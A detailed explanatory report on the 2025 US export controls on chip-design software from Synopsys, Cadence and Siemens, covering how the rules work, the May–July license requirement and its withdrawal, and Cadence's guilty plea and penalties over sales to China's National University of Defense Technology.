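# Synopsys, Cadence and the 2025 US export controls on chip-design software

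## Chip-design software, the two companies and US export law before May 2025

Electronic design automation (EDA) is the software and hardware that engineers use to design, simulate and check chips before a factory makes them. Two California companies, Synopsys and Cadence Design Systems, sell most of the tools used to develop the world's advanced chips, including the processors that train and run AI models. In May 2025 the US government began requiring licenses for sales of this software to China, then withdrew the requirement at the start of July. Later that month Cadence agreed to plead guilty over earlier sales to a Chinese military university. The license requirement was based on the customer's location and the Cadence case on the customer's identity, which different parts of US export law cover.

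### From specification to factory file

The designers of an AI accelerator, for example, which is a processor for the arithmetic of neural networks, first settle its architecture: how many computing cores it has, how much memory sits beside them, and how much power the chip may draw. They then write code, in a language such as Verilog, that describes which data move between the chip's storage cells at each tick of the clock. Engineers call this level of description the register transfer level, or RTL. The code looks somewhat like a computer program and does not specify the position of any transistor.

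Synthesis software converts the code into a network of logic gates. The engineer supplies the code, the factory's constraints, and targets for speed and power, and the software searches for a network that satisfies them. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Synopsys CEO Sassine Ghazi About Designing Chips*, Ghazi agrees that the software is comparable to a compiler. In the early 1980s engineers drew these circuits by hand, which was practical when the largest chips had thousands of transistors. In 2024 Ghazi put the number of transistors at 200 to 300 billion.

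The next stage, place and route, positions the gates and wires them together. It takes the most time because the tool has to meet the factory's rules and the design targets across millions of variables. Ghazi gave the example of an older tool that could handle about a million gates in a week's run, so customers cut their chips into million-gate pieces, even where another division would have made a better chip. Since 2020 Synopsys has sold software that uses reinforcement learning to search for good layouts, and an engineer who once launched four or five trial runs may now launch thousands.

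Designers check their work throughout the process. Simulators test whether the RTL code behaves as intended, and other programs test whether the gates and the layout still match the code. For AI processors, some of these tests would take weeks or months in software, according to Cadence's annual report for 2024 (*Form 10-K*). Emulation hardware cuts that to hours or a few days. Emulators, such as Cadence's Palladium and Synopsys' ZeBu, are large machines that imitate the unbuilt chip closely enough to run its low-level software, so programmers can start work months before the chip is made.

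Much of the accelerator does not have to be designed from scratch. The circuits that connect it to high-bandwidth memory or to the rest of a server follow industry standards, so customers have little reason to design their own. Synopsys and Cadence license these circuits as ready-made blocks, known as design IP. Design IP brought in 31 percent of Synopsys' revenue in fiscal 2024.

The last step is sign-off, a final round of checks on timing, power and the geometry of the layout. If the design passes, the team exports a file, usually in GDSII format, that describes the shapes on every layer of the chip. The factory makes its masks from that file. A mistake that reaches the factory is very expensive. Ghazi spoke of spending hundreds of millions on manufacturing, only to find that the chip does not work.

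### Why designers stay with their suppliers

Most companies that design chips have them made by a foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan. The design software has to model that foundry's process accurately, or the sign-off checks are unreliable. In Investment Reports' *Anirudh Devgan* (2024), Cadence's chief executive says that Nvidia designs products, TSMC manufactures them and Cadence supplies the design software.

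Until roughly the 5-nanometer generation, Ghazi told Stratechery, Synopsys worked with TSMC to certify its tools and worked with the customer separately. At 3 nanometers and below, he could not think of a customer that didn't work jointly with Synopsys and TSMC. The foundry also keeps revising the process after launch, so the software has to be updated to match. Cadence's licenses generally run for two or three years and include updates throughout, so a customer that loses its supplier also loses the updates. Licensed IP adds to the difficulty because someone has to port each block to each new process.

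Designers can move some work between Synopsys and Cadence because the design languages and many of the file formats are common standards. Synopsys' *Form 10-K* for fiscal 2024 stresses that its products exchange data with other vendors' tools, and it describes the market as highly competitive. Designing an advanced chip without any tools from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens EDA is much harder. China has state-backed funds that aim to change this, and Cadence names half a dozen emerging Chinese rivals, including Huada Empyrean, but a vendor that covers one step of the design flow is still far from covering all of it.

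### The companies and their chiefs

Siemens EDA, the third large supplier, belongs to the German industrial group Siemens. The three firms together held more than 70 percent of China's EDA market, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025).

Just before the 2025 restriction, China accounted for a larger share of revenue at Synopsys than at Cadence. Synopsys reported Chinese revenue of $989.5 million for fiscal 2024, about 16 percent of its $6.13 billion total, up from $855.0 million the year before. Cadence's Chinese revenue fell over the same period from $679.5 million, or 17 percent of its total, to $573.1 million, or 12 percent of $4.64 billion. Cadence attributed the fall mainly to lower sales of hardware and IP. It books much of the revenue from these products on delivery, so the share for a single year can be misleading.

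Ghazi studied electrical engineering at Georgia Tech and the University of Tennessee, and worked as a design engineer at Intel before joining Synopsys in 1998. After many years in sales, Ghazi ran the company's largest product group, became chief operating officer in 2020, and succeeded co-founder Aart de Geus as chief executive in January 2024.

Anirudh Devgan holds a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering from Carnegie Mellon University and managed a business unit at Magma Design Automation, another EDA company, until 2012. Devgan then joined Cadence, rose through research and development to become president in 2017, and has been chief executive since December 2021.

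### How the export rules work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of commercial goods, software and technology, including "dual-use" items with both civilian and military applications. According to slides from an export-controls webinar by the ESD Alliance (2026), the design-software industry's trade group, the rules cover everything in the United States, American products wherever they are, and some foreign products made with American technology or containing enough controlled American content. Sending controlled software abroad electronically is an export. Passing it to a new user within the same foreign country is a "transfer" rather than an export, but the rules cover that too. Letting a customer run a program on the vendor's own servers does not inherently involve an export, though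 downloading the program may.

Whether a sale needs a license depends partly on the product. BIS assigns sensitive items an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The May 2025 restriction centered on 3D991, in which the 3 stands for electronics and the D for software. Its companion code, 3E991, covers technology, meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Items in this low tier are controlled chiefly for anti-terrorism reasons, which require a license only for exports to a handful of countries, not including China. Sellers could therefore ordinarily export 3D991 software to chip designers in China without a license.

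The customer's identity can override all of that. The Entity List names foreign parties to whom exports under the EAR need a license, and BIS adds to it often. A program that the Shanghai designer can receive without a license would need one if the customer were a listed party. Cadence told investors that some of its customers were on the list, and that it might be liable if a customer resold its products to a listed party without Cadence's knowledge. A vendor therefore has to know who is really behind an order. ESD Alliance recommends automated screening that also catches approximate name matches, with rechecks after the first sale.

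Separate rules cover military end users, meaning foreign armed forces and bodies that support them. The rules apply to China and six other countries. BIS publishes a list of these users, but the rules can also apply to organizations that are not on it.

BIS can also send an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that certain exports now need a license, without publishing a rule for everyone else. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* explains that the letter binds only its recipient and that breaching it is treated like breaching any other license requirement. The law firm notes that BIS had typically used such letters for specific items going to specific entities or destinations. In April 2025 BIS used one to restrict exports of Nvidia's H20 AI chip to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The May 2025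 letters then required a license for 3D991 software going to any customer in China, which implies that the 3D991 classification did not already carry that requirement.

### Controls on design software, 2022 to 2024

BIS had by then restricted some design software directly, though narrowly. The first of these controls came from an international agreement. BIS's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022), published that August, put into US law controls that the 42 states of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods, had agreed in December 2021. One of the four technologies was software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, which the industry was adopting for its most advanced processes. In these transistors the gate, which switches the current on and off, surrounds the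 channel completely, whereas in the previous design it covers three sides. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Implements Additional Controls* (2022) records that the software received a new code, ECCN 3D006, and that the control was scheduled to take effect on October 14, 2022, two months after the other three.

Section 744.23 of the EAR instead restricts software based on how it will be used. An exporter needs a license for any chip-design software subject to the EAR if it knows that someone will use the software to design an "advanced-node" chip for production in Macau or in a group of arms-embargoed countries that includes China. For logic chips, advanced-node means roughly 14 or 16 nanometers and below. The same requirement covers software that simulates the manufacturing process.

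Whether this clause applies depends on what the exporter knows and where the factory is. It does not cover a Chinese company designing a 5-nanometer phone processor for manufacture in Taiwan, although other rules might. Chinese factories face a stricter test. If a plant makes chips and the exporter does not know whether any of them are advanced, the exporter still needs a license to supply electronics software for developing or producing chips there.

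In December 2024 BIS added two more codes, which the ESD Alliance lists among the newer software controls. Code 3D992 covers software for designing packages that combine several chips. Code 3D993 covers, among other things, design software for multipatterning, which prints fine features by exposing a layer more than once. Combining chips in one package is common in AI accelerators, and multipatterning lets a factory print finer features with older lithography machines, so both techniques are useful to a country that cannot buy the newest equipment.

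The same rule dealt with license keys, the codes that unlock a program for a set term. BIS (2024) presented this as a clarification that a key falls under the same controls as the software or hardware it unlocks. This matters in EDA because customers mostly rent their tools. Even if a Chinese company already has a program on its own servers, sending it a renewal key requires an export license if exporting the program would.

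The software controls existed alongside a much larger set of controls on AI chips. On October 7, 2022, a week before the gate-all-around control was due to begin, BIS restricted China's access to advanced computing chips, the equipment for making them and items for supercomputers. BIS (2023) said the aim was to limit China's military modernization and its ability to violate human rights. The chip controls stop Chinese buyers from importing finished accelerators above certain thresholds, which gives Chinese firms a reason to design their own. The software controls make some of that design work harder. Another code, 3D001, covers software "specially designed" to develop various advanced computing items, but it probably does not cover a general-purpose layout tool, which can be used to design a car maker's chip as well as an AI accelerator.

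So most of the trade continued. In December 2024 Synopsys wrote that it believed the export regulations "do not materially impact our business at this time", but warned that it expected further changes. It also disclosed that BIS had subpoenaed it for records of transactions with certain Chinese entities. Cadence had received its own subpoena in February 2021 over sales in China, and by the end of 2024 it was discussing a resolution with BIS and the Justice Department.

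## May 23 to July 2, 2025: the license requirement, the companies' responses and its withdrawal

On May 23, 2025, BIS told Cadence and Siemens that they needed a license to sell chip-design software to customers in China. It notified Synopsys by letter six days later, after the press had reported the restriction and Synopsys had issued a revenue forecast that assumed no change in export controls. Transport Topics' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks* calls this a "chaotic six-day period".

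### What the letters required

Cadence's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors from early July, sets out the terms. Cadence needed a license to export, re-export or transfer within a country any EDA software or technology classified under 3D991 or 3E991 if a party to the transaction was in China or was a Chinese "military end user" anywhere in the world. The first condition depended on location, not nationality, so it could apply to an American chip company with engineers in Shanghai.

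According to Kirkland & Ellis, BIS said there was an unacceptable risk that the shipments would serve a military end use in China or reach a Chinese military end user. The wording closely follows the military end-user rule in the EAR, which lets BIS impose a license requirement by letter on this ground. The law firm considered this a novel use of an "is informed" letter because BIS treated a whole country as the diversion risk.

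BIS would review license requests case by case, according to two people who spoke to Freifeld for the Reuters report *US curbs chip design software and other shipments to China*, so the requirement was not formally a ban. Chinese customers could keep running software they had already installed, but Kirkland & Ellis read the letters as prohibiting updates, patches and other services without a license. Without updates, installed tools would gradually fall behind the foundries' processes, and customers whose keys ran out in June presumably could not renew them unless BIS granted a license.

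### May 28: the press reports and the Synopsys call

The Financial Times broke the story on Wednesday, May 28. Reuters then reported that Washington had told many companies to stop shipping to China without a license and had revoked some existing licenses. The products included design software, chemicals for chipmaking, butane and ethane, machine tools and aviation equipment. A former Commerce Department official told Reuters that the EDA companies were "the true choke point", and that officials had considered restricting their tools since the first Trump administration but had rejected the idea as too aggressive. Cadence declined to comment. Its shares closed down 10.7 percent that day, and Synopsys shares fell 9.6 percent.

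Synopsys reported its quarterly results that afternoon. In its press release, Synopsys (2025) kept its full-year revenue forecast at $6.745 billion to $6.805 billion and said its targets assumed "no further changes to export control restrictions". On the call with analysts, Ghazi brought up the news before taking the first question. He said the company was "aware of the reporting and speculations" but had "not received a notice from BIS", and that the forecast "reflects our current understanding of BIS export restrictions" (*SNPS Q2 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025).

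One analyst pointed out that EDA vendors had usually known what the Commerce Department was considering, and asked whether Synopsys would have heard by now if a broad restriction were close. Ghazi replied that the company had received warning in some past cases but not in others, and added that "we have not received anything from BIS". Another analyst asked whether Synopsys could still promise double-digit growth if its sales to China stopped. Ghazi declined to speculate about a halt and repeated that the company was confident in its growth targets.

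The forecast already included a weaker year in China under the existing rules, but made no allowance for a new license requirement. Ghazi said Chinese revenue had fallen 28 percent in the first half of the fiscal year, and blamed both the Chinese economy and the cumulative effect of earlier restrictions. An analyst on the call recalled that Synopsys had started the year expecting China to grow about as fast as the rest of the company. Synopsys now expected a decline there, which it thought other regions would make up for.

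A CNBC report carried by NBC DFW says that Ghazi "disputed" the news, but his words on the call were narrower. He said that Synopsys had no letter, which is consistent with the company's later disclosures, and did not say whether Cadence or Siemens had one. It is unclear why BIS wrote to Synopsys so much later than to the other two. The decision to reaffirm the forecast is easier to question, since detailed reports of a restriction had been out for hours. But Synopsys had no terms from which to calculate a loss, and it stated its assumption openly. Shares in both companies recovered 3.5 percent in after-hours trading, which suggests that investors were somewhat reassured.

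### May 29 and 30: Synopsys gets its letter

On Thursday, May 29, a day after issuing its forecast, Synopsys announced that it had received a letter from BIS "informing Synopsys of new export restrictions related to China", and suspended its guidance for both the quarter and the full year. The company said it was assessing the effect on its business, but gave no product codes, description of the affected customers or reason for the restriction.

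Cadence disclosed its own letter the same day, six days after receiving it. Its disclosure was more detailed than Synopsys', and most of what outsiders knew about the terms that week came from it. Synopsys later described its letter in similar detail in its quarterly report for May to July 2025. It called the document an "is-informed" letter and gave the same two codes and the same two conditions, a party in China or a Chinese military end user anywhere, but did not mention BIS's finding about military diversion in that description.

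On May 30, Synopsys wrote to its staff in China, in a letter seen by Reuters and reported in Free Malaysia Today's *Synopsys halts China sales due to US export restrictions* (2025). The company's "initial interpretation" was that the new rules "broadly prohibit the sales of our products and services in China". It was blocking sales and deliveries there and taking no new orders until it had clarification. The measures covered every customer in China, including employees of global companies working at Chinese sites. Synopsys also shut Chinese customers out of SolvNetPlus, its online support portal.

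Synopsys stopped more than the BIS letter required. The letter required licenses for software and technology under two codes, but Synopsys also sells emulation hardware and design IP, some of which may fall outside those codes. Synopsys had received the letter only a day earlier and risked penalties for each unlicensed export, so it had good reason to stop everything first and sort its products afterwards.

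In early June, Synopsys resumed sales of some hardware and IP and reopened its support portal without some of the documents on EDA software, a source told Mo and Goh of Reuters. The core design tools remained unavailable. The source said this still prevented Synopsys from winning new customers, because a customer needs the design software to use the IP and hardware.

Tom's Hardware, citing the Taiwanese outlet Digitimes, reported that Chinese engineers had also regained access to Cadence's support portal, shortly after Presidents Trump and Xi spoke by phone on June 5. A narrower reading of the rules by the companies' lawyers would explain the restored access at least as well as an early shift in the US position, because BIS did not withdraw its letters for another four weeks.

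### How the three companies differed

Siemens commented publicly on June 4 in *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (Hemmelgarn, 2025). Hemmelgarn, who heads the group's industrial software business, wrote that Siemens had restricted access to software and technology under 3D991 and 3E991 and was working with "stakeholders in the US and China" to limit the effects. The restrictions he described matched the codes in the letter, whereas Synopsys had begun with a general stop.

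Cadence said that it was seeking clarification from BIS and left its guidance in place. But it later told investors that its revenue in China fell during the restriction, mainly because it delivered less software there, and in July it had to restore access for "affected customers". All three companies therefore cut off at least some of their Chinese customers, and Synopsys and Cadence differed most clearly in what they told investors.

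Part of that difference probably comes from timing. On May 28, Synopsys had based its forecast on unchanged export controls, an assumption that was false by the next day. Synopsys was also more exposed to China than Cadence. Cadence's decision implied that it thought it could still meet its targets, or expected the restriction to be short or licenses to be available, but it did not say which.

Devgan appears to have made no public comment on the restriction between May 23 and July 2, so the evidence for Cadence's position in those weeks comes from its filings. Ghazi answered questions about the reports live, but Synopsys had not yet received a letter.

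### The Ansys purchase

Synopsys had a further reason to be careful in China. In January 2024 it had agreed to buy Ansys, a maker of engineering simulation software, for about $35 billion. Ansys's software can calculate how heat and mechanical stress will affect a package of several chips, which chip designers increasingly need to know. By the May 28 call, the only approval still outstanding was from China's merger regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR).

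Ghazi told analysts Synopsys was "actively negotiating with SAMR" and still expected to close the purchase by the end of June. Asked for a plan B, he said completing the purchase was the only scenario the company was considering. Synopsys therefore needed China's approval during the same weeks that the US government required it to cut off Chinese customers.

On June 13 the Financial Times reported that SAMR had postponed its approval of Synopsys's purchase of Ansys after the US tightened its export controls. The review had already reached its last stage, and people had expected a decision by the end of the month, according to Reuters's summary of the report. On June 30 Synopsys and Ansys said they were "at an advanced stage" with the Chinese regulator, and did not mention export controls. SAMR then approved the deal with conditions, before the purchase closed on July 17, a date Synopsys later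 confirmed. Skadden's *China Is Clearing More Global Deals* (2025) presents the approval as a sign of Beijing's pragmatism toward foreign mergers.

The order of events suggests that China used the merger as leverage of its own, but the evidence is limited. The report of a postponement relies on unnamed sources. Ghazi had said in May that the talks with SAMR concerned "purely the merits" of the deal, and a complicated merger review can overrun by a few weeks for ordinary reasons.

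### Military risk or bargaining over rare earths

The US government's letters gave a military reason for the restriction, and that reason had some basis. Design software is useful for military chips, and a seller cannot easily tell what a customer will design with it. The former official's account shows that people in the government had wanted such a restriction years before the 2025 trade dispute. Cadence was then negotiating a settlement over earlier sales to a Chinese military university, so the Commerce Department had a concrete case of the kind of diversion it described. *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise calls the order the latest effort to hinder China's development of advanced chips.

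The other account starts with rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for motors, electronics and weapons. China dominates their production and requires licenses to export them. In May, US and Chinese negotiators agreed in Geneva to reduce tariffs, but each side soon accused the other of breaking the agreement. Washington complained that China was still holding back rare earths, and Beijing objected to new US guidance meant to restrict the use of Huawei's chips, even inside China. According to CSIS's *London Calling*, the US then imposed the controls on design software, jet engines and ethane "in response to China's continued rare earth controls".

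That the restrictions were meant to create leverage for trade talks was only a suspicion when the letters first became public. Freifeld wrote on May 28 that their purpose was unclear in this respect. The Commerce Department told her that it was reviewing exports of strategic significance to China and had imposed some license requirements "while the review is pending", which suggests that the measure was provisional but not that it was a bargaining position.

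In June, senior US officials publicly described an exchange of eased export controls for Chinese rare earths. The June 5 call between the two presidents led to talks in London on June 9 and 10. As the talks opened, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said on CNBC that after a handshake "any export controls from the U.S. will be eased" and China would release rare earths in volume. He made an exception for "very, very high end Nvidia stuff", with the H20 AI chip as the example, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). After the talks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, said, "We will take off our countermeasures as they approve these magnets", as quoted by The Washington Times (2025).

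The software restriction remained in place after the London talks. Negotiators still needed their presidents' approval, and the two sides spent another two weeks on the details. On June 26 Lutnick said they had signed the framework, and again said China had to deliver first. Once the rare earths arrived, "we'll take down our countermeasures", he said, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US-China Deal Signed to Ease Respective Export Controls, Lutnick Says* (2025). Fortune (2025) listed chip software among those countermeasures, along with ethane and jet engines. The next day China's commerce ministry confirmed China's side of the agreement. According to S&P Global's *China, US establish trade framework for 'controlled item' exports* (2025), China would review and approve applications to export controlled items, and the US would cancel restrictive measures.

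Lutnick does not mention design software in the quoted statements, so its place in the bargain is partly an inference. The law firm HSF Kramer bases that inference on timing, since Washington lifted its restrictions on design software, jet engines and ethane at almost the same time, on July 2 and 3. Ethane is mainly a raw material for plastics, so a search for things that China needed to import would explain why the government restricted it in the same weeks as EDA software and released both together, but a concern about military chips would not. Trivium China (2025), a research firm, also thought the software ban looked like a negotiating tactic, partly because keeping it would have been so disruptive.

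Both motives could have been present. Officials who had long wanted to restrict EDA software may have used the trade dispute as an occasion to do so. But the military rationale does not explain why BIS withdrew the license requirement. BIS had found that sales to anywhere in China posed an unacceptable risk, and there is no public sign that the risk had changed 40 days later. Officials said they were waiting for the supply of rare earths.

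### July 2: the withdrawal

BIS wrote to Cadence and Synopsys again on July 2, rescinding the requirement with immediate effect. Synopsys announced this the same day and said it was working to restore access to the restricted products in China. Cadence notified investors on July 3. Siemens was the first to finish, and Hemmelgarn wrote in a second statement, also on July 3, that the company had already restored full access and resumed sales and support. Neither Synopsys nor Cadence reported that BIS had given a reason or set any new condition on their sales.

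The restriction lasted 40 days for Cadence and 34 for Synopsys. Synopsys said on July 2 that it was still assessing the effect on its finances. Cadence warned in the list of risks attached to its notice that some customers it had cut off might already have found replacements for its software.

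## July 28, 2025: Cadence's guilty plea over sales to a Chinese military university

Less than four weeks after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) withdrew the May 2025 restriction, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate much older export controls. Its customer was the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a Chinese university under the Central Military Commission. On July 28, 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice filed its *Information*, a charging document that does not require a grand jury, and the *Plea Agreement* (2025). BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* ended the civil case over the same sales. Cadence admitted the conduct in both settlements, so the main facts are not in dispute.

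### Sales to NUDT under another name

BIS put NUDT on the Entity List on February 18, 2015, because the university had used American processors and boards to build the TianHe-1A and TianHe-2 supercomputers, which US officials believed supported simulations of nuclear explosions. Cadence's export control officer emailed staff about the listing the same day and wrote that "export licenses will be required if sales are made", but the company never applied for a license.

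Since 2002, Cadence's Chinese subsidiary, Cadence China, had been selling to a customer called Central South CAD Center (CSCC), which was an alias for NUDT. The customer database gave CSCC's address as 54 Beiya Road, Changsha, which does not exist, but 54 Deya Road is on the NUDT campus. Cadence China kept supplying the university for more than five years after the listing. Employees installed hardware on the campus, and NUDT personnel downloaded software and design IP from Cadence's portals.

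BIS divided the 56 exports as follows:

| What Cadence supplied | Exports | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, sold | 10 | $21.96 million |
| Software, sold | 17 | $2.63 million |
| Design IP, sold | 7 | $10.79 million |
| Hardware, lent | 22 | $9.93 million |
| Total | 56 | $45.31 million |

Besides revenue, the total includes the market value of the loaned machines and of some products for which Cadence had recorded no revenue. Hardware sales and loans made up about 70 percent of the total, and software sales less than 6 percent. The hardware fell mainly under code 3B991, which the May 2025 letters did not name. A rule like the one in those letters would therefore have missed most of this trade by value, although the Entity List covered all of it.

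The equipment was useful for advanced work. In a 2019 account review, Cadence China's sales team listed support for a 7-nanometer project among its plans for CSCC.

### What staff in China knew and hid

In May 2015, three months after the listing, Cadence's head of sales in China emailed colleagues that they could call the customer "CSCC" in English but should write the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". The following January, the account's salesperson told a NUDT professor that future projects could use the CSCC name or another entity's. The professor agreed to keep using the CSCC name.

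The sales team knew both the rule and the customer's identity. In March 2016 a regional sales director prepared a presentation that listed NUDT as one of four supercomputing centers the US had "embargoed". That August, Cadence China was still writing training invitations for CSCC staff, with a promise that NUDT would pay their expenses. Its employees emailed license keys to NUDT addresses and handled contract documents from 2017 and 2018 that named the university as the party.

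One technician called the site a "military based campus", and another explained that the customer had no email or internet access there because of strict military rules. In October 2019 a sales group director had a colleague recall a weekly email about customers and resend it without the reference to the People's Liberation Army.

Commissions may explain some of this. In 2020, commissions potentially attributable to CSCC made up almost half of the salesperson's total pay. For three more senior sales managers, the share was between 0.47 and 1.44 percent, so they had much less to gain personally from the account.

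Cadence admitted that some employees in China had hidden the connection from its compliance staff, or at least had not disclosed it. Until 2019, Cadence had only one export control officer for its whole compliance program.

### What managers outside China knew

The strongest evidence outside China concerns a sales vice president at Cadence's Singapore subsidiary, who oversaw the Asia Pacific market. In December 2015 he sent a conference invitation to a NUDT email address. When the message bounced, he told the salesperson in China that his "invitation to CSCC is rejected" and asked for someone to deliver it in person. He also received weekly reports that discussed technical support for NUDT.

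BIS quotes more emails from a vice president in charge of the region, who appears to be the same person. In August 2016 he complained that Cadence was losing business because it would not ship new hardware to CSCC until the customer paid an overdue bill. He described CSCC as the chip designer for the TianHe supercomputer, and repeated this in June 2017 to a senior vice president, who replied, "Cool. We can meet their needs. Let's sign them up." NUDT was listed because of TianHe, so the description should have led someone to ask who CSCC was, but it does not prove that the senior vice president knew.

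Cadence's finance department had a different warning about CSCC: it had run credit reviews of the company since 2011 without ever obtaining its accounts. In April 2020 a credit manager wrote that "there is literally nothing about them in English", and a colleague had found nothing in Chinese either. Two credit databases had no entry for the company. A vice president in finance suggested relying on CSCC's payment history, although that history was the reason for the review, and Cadence China went on to export another $15.6 million of products to CSCC. Cadence had asked CSCC in January 2019 for a letter confirming that no prohibited user was involved, but such a letter would be weak evidence from a customer whose existence could not be verified.

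The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that these finance and management staff knew things that should have prompted further checks, which is weaker than finding that they knew CSCC was NUDT. The criminal charge required knowing and willful conduct, whereas the civil charges over these sales required only "reason to know", which includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS wrote in its public announcement that employees of the Chinese subsidiary "knowingly transferred" the technology. The plea agreement supports that wording for some employees in China, but not for everyone who approved a sale.

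### The September 2020 hold and the transfer to Phytium

In mid-2020 BIS changed its rules on military end users, and Cadence's compliance staff reviewed the company's Chinese customers in response. They found no public record of CSCC, but Cadence's own files contained contacts with NUDT email addresses and evidence of hardware on the university's campus. Cadence stopped doing business with CSCC around September 10, 2020.

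In early October, the head of CSCC sent a complaint to a senior Cadence executive, stating that CSCC was "effectively" Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that supplied processors for TianHe. The executive forwarded the complaint to other senior executives and remarked that Cadence "did not learn the painful lesson", since its competitors were still selling to CSCC. Cadence then agreed to move CSCC's contracts to Phytium, which paid nothing for them.

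Cadence made some checks before the transfer. Phytium was a separate legal entity, provided addresses that Cadence could verify, and signed an assurance that its products would not support military items. It was not yet on the Entity List. But these checks did not address the legal problem, which was the history of the goods. General Prohibition Ten forbids a company to transfer or service an item that it knows has been involved in a violation of the export rules. Cadence had found that CSCC was tied to NUDT, so moving CSCC's software and IP to Phytium was a new violation.

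By this stage, Cadence employees outside the sales office also knew that CSCC and Phytium were connected. In November 2020, a vice president and deputy general counsel who was arranging the transfer wrote of the two companies, "we also know they are related with respect to all these transactions". Another vice president wrote about CSCC's expiring hardware loans, "Our first priority is to keep them happy." In January 2021, a materials manager called CSCC and Phytium "the same customer" and sent the audit letters for both to one person, who Cadence China knew was associated with NUDT.

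Cadence transferred the software and IP between November 11, 2020, and February 1, 2021. It received a subpoena from BIS that February. On March 31, it stopped dealing with Phytium before any hardware was transferred, eight days before Phytium's Entity List designation took effect. BIS sent Cadence an "is informed" letter about CSCC in November 2021 and added CSCC to the Entity List as an alias for NUDT in June 2022.

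Anti-Corruption Report's *Cadence's $140M Settlement Recalibrates Subsidiary Export Control Risks* notes that some might consider it aggressive to pursue Cadence for the actions of its Chinese subsidiary. That objection has some merit for the CSCC sales, which staff in China ran and partly concealed, but much less for the Phytium transfer, which a company lawyer organized after Cadence had discovered the connection to NUDT.

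### Why the counts differ

The criminal papers refer to "at least 56" unlawful exports, the same 56 that BIS lists. BIS charged 61 violations because it added two for Phytium (one for the completed transfer of software and IP, and one for the attempted transfer of hardware) and three for downloads by other companies.

Those companies were the Russian chipmaker Mikron and two Chinese firms, Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Cadence had cut off all three after BIS put them on the Entity List, but gaps in its systems let them keep downloading software at various times between September 2016 and December 2021. Most of the downloads were of little use without license keys, which Cadence did not supply. The downloads are not part of the criminal charge.

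The U.S. Department of Justice's press release, *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, gives a third figure of "at least 59" exports. This may be the sum of the 56 exports and the three download charges. But the release's count covers a period that ended with the CSCC account in September 2020, and the downloads continued into 2021. The figure of 56 is safer because BIS itemized it and Cadence admitted it.

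### How the penalty reaches $140.6 million

The maximum fine for a crime like this one is twice the gross gain. The two sides agreed to treat the full $45.3 million as the gain, which set the maximum at $90.6 million. Prosecutors took off 20 percent for cooperation and improvements to Cadence's compliance program, leaving a fine of about $72.5 million. Cadence also agreed to forfeit the $45.3 million, bringing the criminal total to $117.8 million.

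BIS imposed a civil penalty of $95.3 million. Simply adding that to the criminal total would give $213.1 million, but each agency credited part of what Cadence paid the other:

| In millions of dollars | Amount imposed | Credit | Amount due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | 72.489 | 24.833 | 47.656 |
| Forfeiture | 45.305 | none | 45.305 |
| BIS civil penalty | 95.312 | 47.656 | 47.656 |
| Total | 213.106 | 72.489 | 140.617 |

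BIS suspended exactly half of its penalty and agreed to count the criminal payment toward it. The credit in the plea agreement reduces the criminal fine to the amount that BIS collects, so the two agencies receive equal shares, apart from the forfeiture.

The net amount is about three times the value of the exports and about 3 percent of Cadence's 2024 revenue. *Commitments and Contingencies*, the note on legal matters in Cadence's 2025 accounts, records a charge of $128.5 million for the year and payments of $140.6 million. Cadence had presumably set aside the difference earlier.

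### Partial credit, probation and audits

Cadence did not voluntarily report the conduct to the Justice Department, so it got no credit for disclosure. Its internal investigation began only after the BIS subpoena, and a grand jury subpoena followed in November 2023. But Cadence then identified important documents for investigators, including unfavorable ones, and brought an employee based abroad to the United States for an interview.

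The U.S. Department of Justice nevertheless withheld full cooperation credit because Cadence did not, on its own initiative, obtain certain employee communications or arrange interviews with some staff in China who had relevant information. The records it handed over came from outside China. The agreement makes future cooperation subject to local law, so Chinese legal restrictions may have contributed to these gaps, though prosecutors did not cite them as a reason. Cadence dismissed the sales group director in February 2021 but kept the salesperson on the CSCC account until September 2024.

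The agreed sentence includes three years of probation, starting on the day of sentencing. Prosecutors can seek up to one more year if Cadence breaks the agreement. They can also agree to end probation early. Cadence must send them a confidential report on its compliance program at least once a year. The first was due by late July 2026. Prosecutors decided against an independent monitor because Cadence had already hired more compliance staff and improved its customer screening. The agreement does not protect any individual from prosecution.

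BIS separately required two internal audits of Cadence's export compliance. They cover the years beginning September 1, 2025, and September 1, 2026, with reports due by March 1, 2027, and March 1, 2028. Cadence's export privileges depend on meeting these terms, and losing them is probably a greater threat to a company with customers around the world than another fine.

### Whether the court accepted the plea

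On July 28 Cadence agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge in Northern California still had to approve the agreement. Under this type of agreement, the judge accepts or rejects the negotiated sentence, and either side can withdraw if the judge rejects it. The parties asked the court to handle the plea and sentencing on the same day. Some coverage went further than the filings. Bloomberg Law's *Cadence Design Admits to Illegally Supplying China, Pays Fine* (2025) reported that Cadence had "pleaded guilty", and the headline of EE Times' *Cadence Found Guilty of Illegally Supplying China Military* (2025) implied a verdict.

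It is unclear whether or when the court sentenced Cadence. The U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025), still described an agreement to plead guilty and listed no judgment when the department updated it on September 12, 2025. Cadence's annual report, *CDNS FY 2025 Form 10 K*, refers to "our probation", which suggests that the court had imposed the sentence. The report also confirms that Cadence paid the $140.6 million between July and September 2025, but this does not help to date the sentence because the agreement required payment within ten business days of signing.

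### Cadence's response, and the dispute over Lip-Bu Tan

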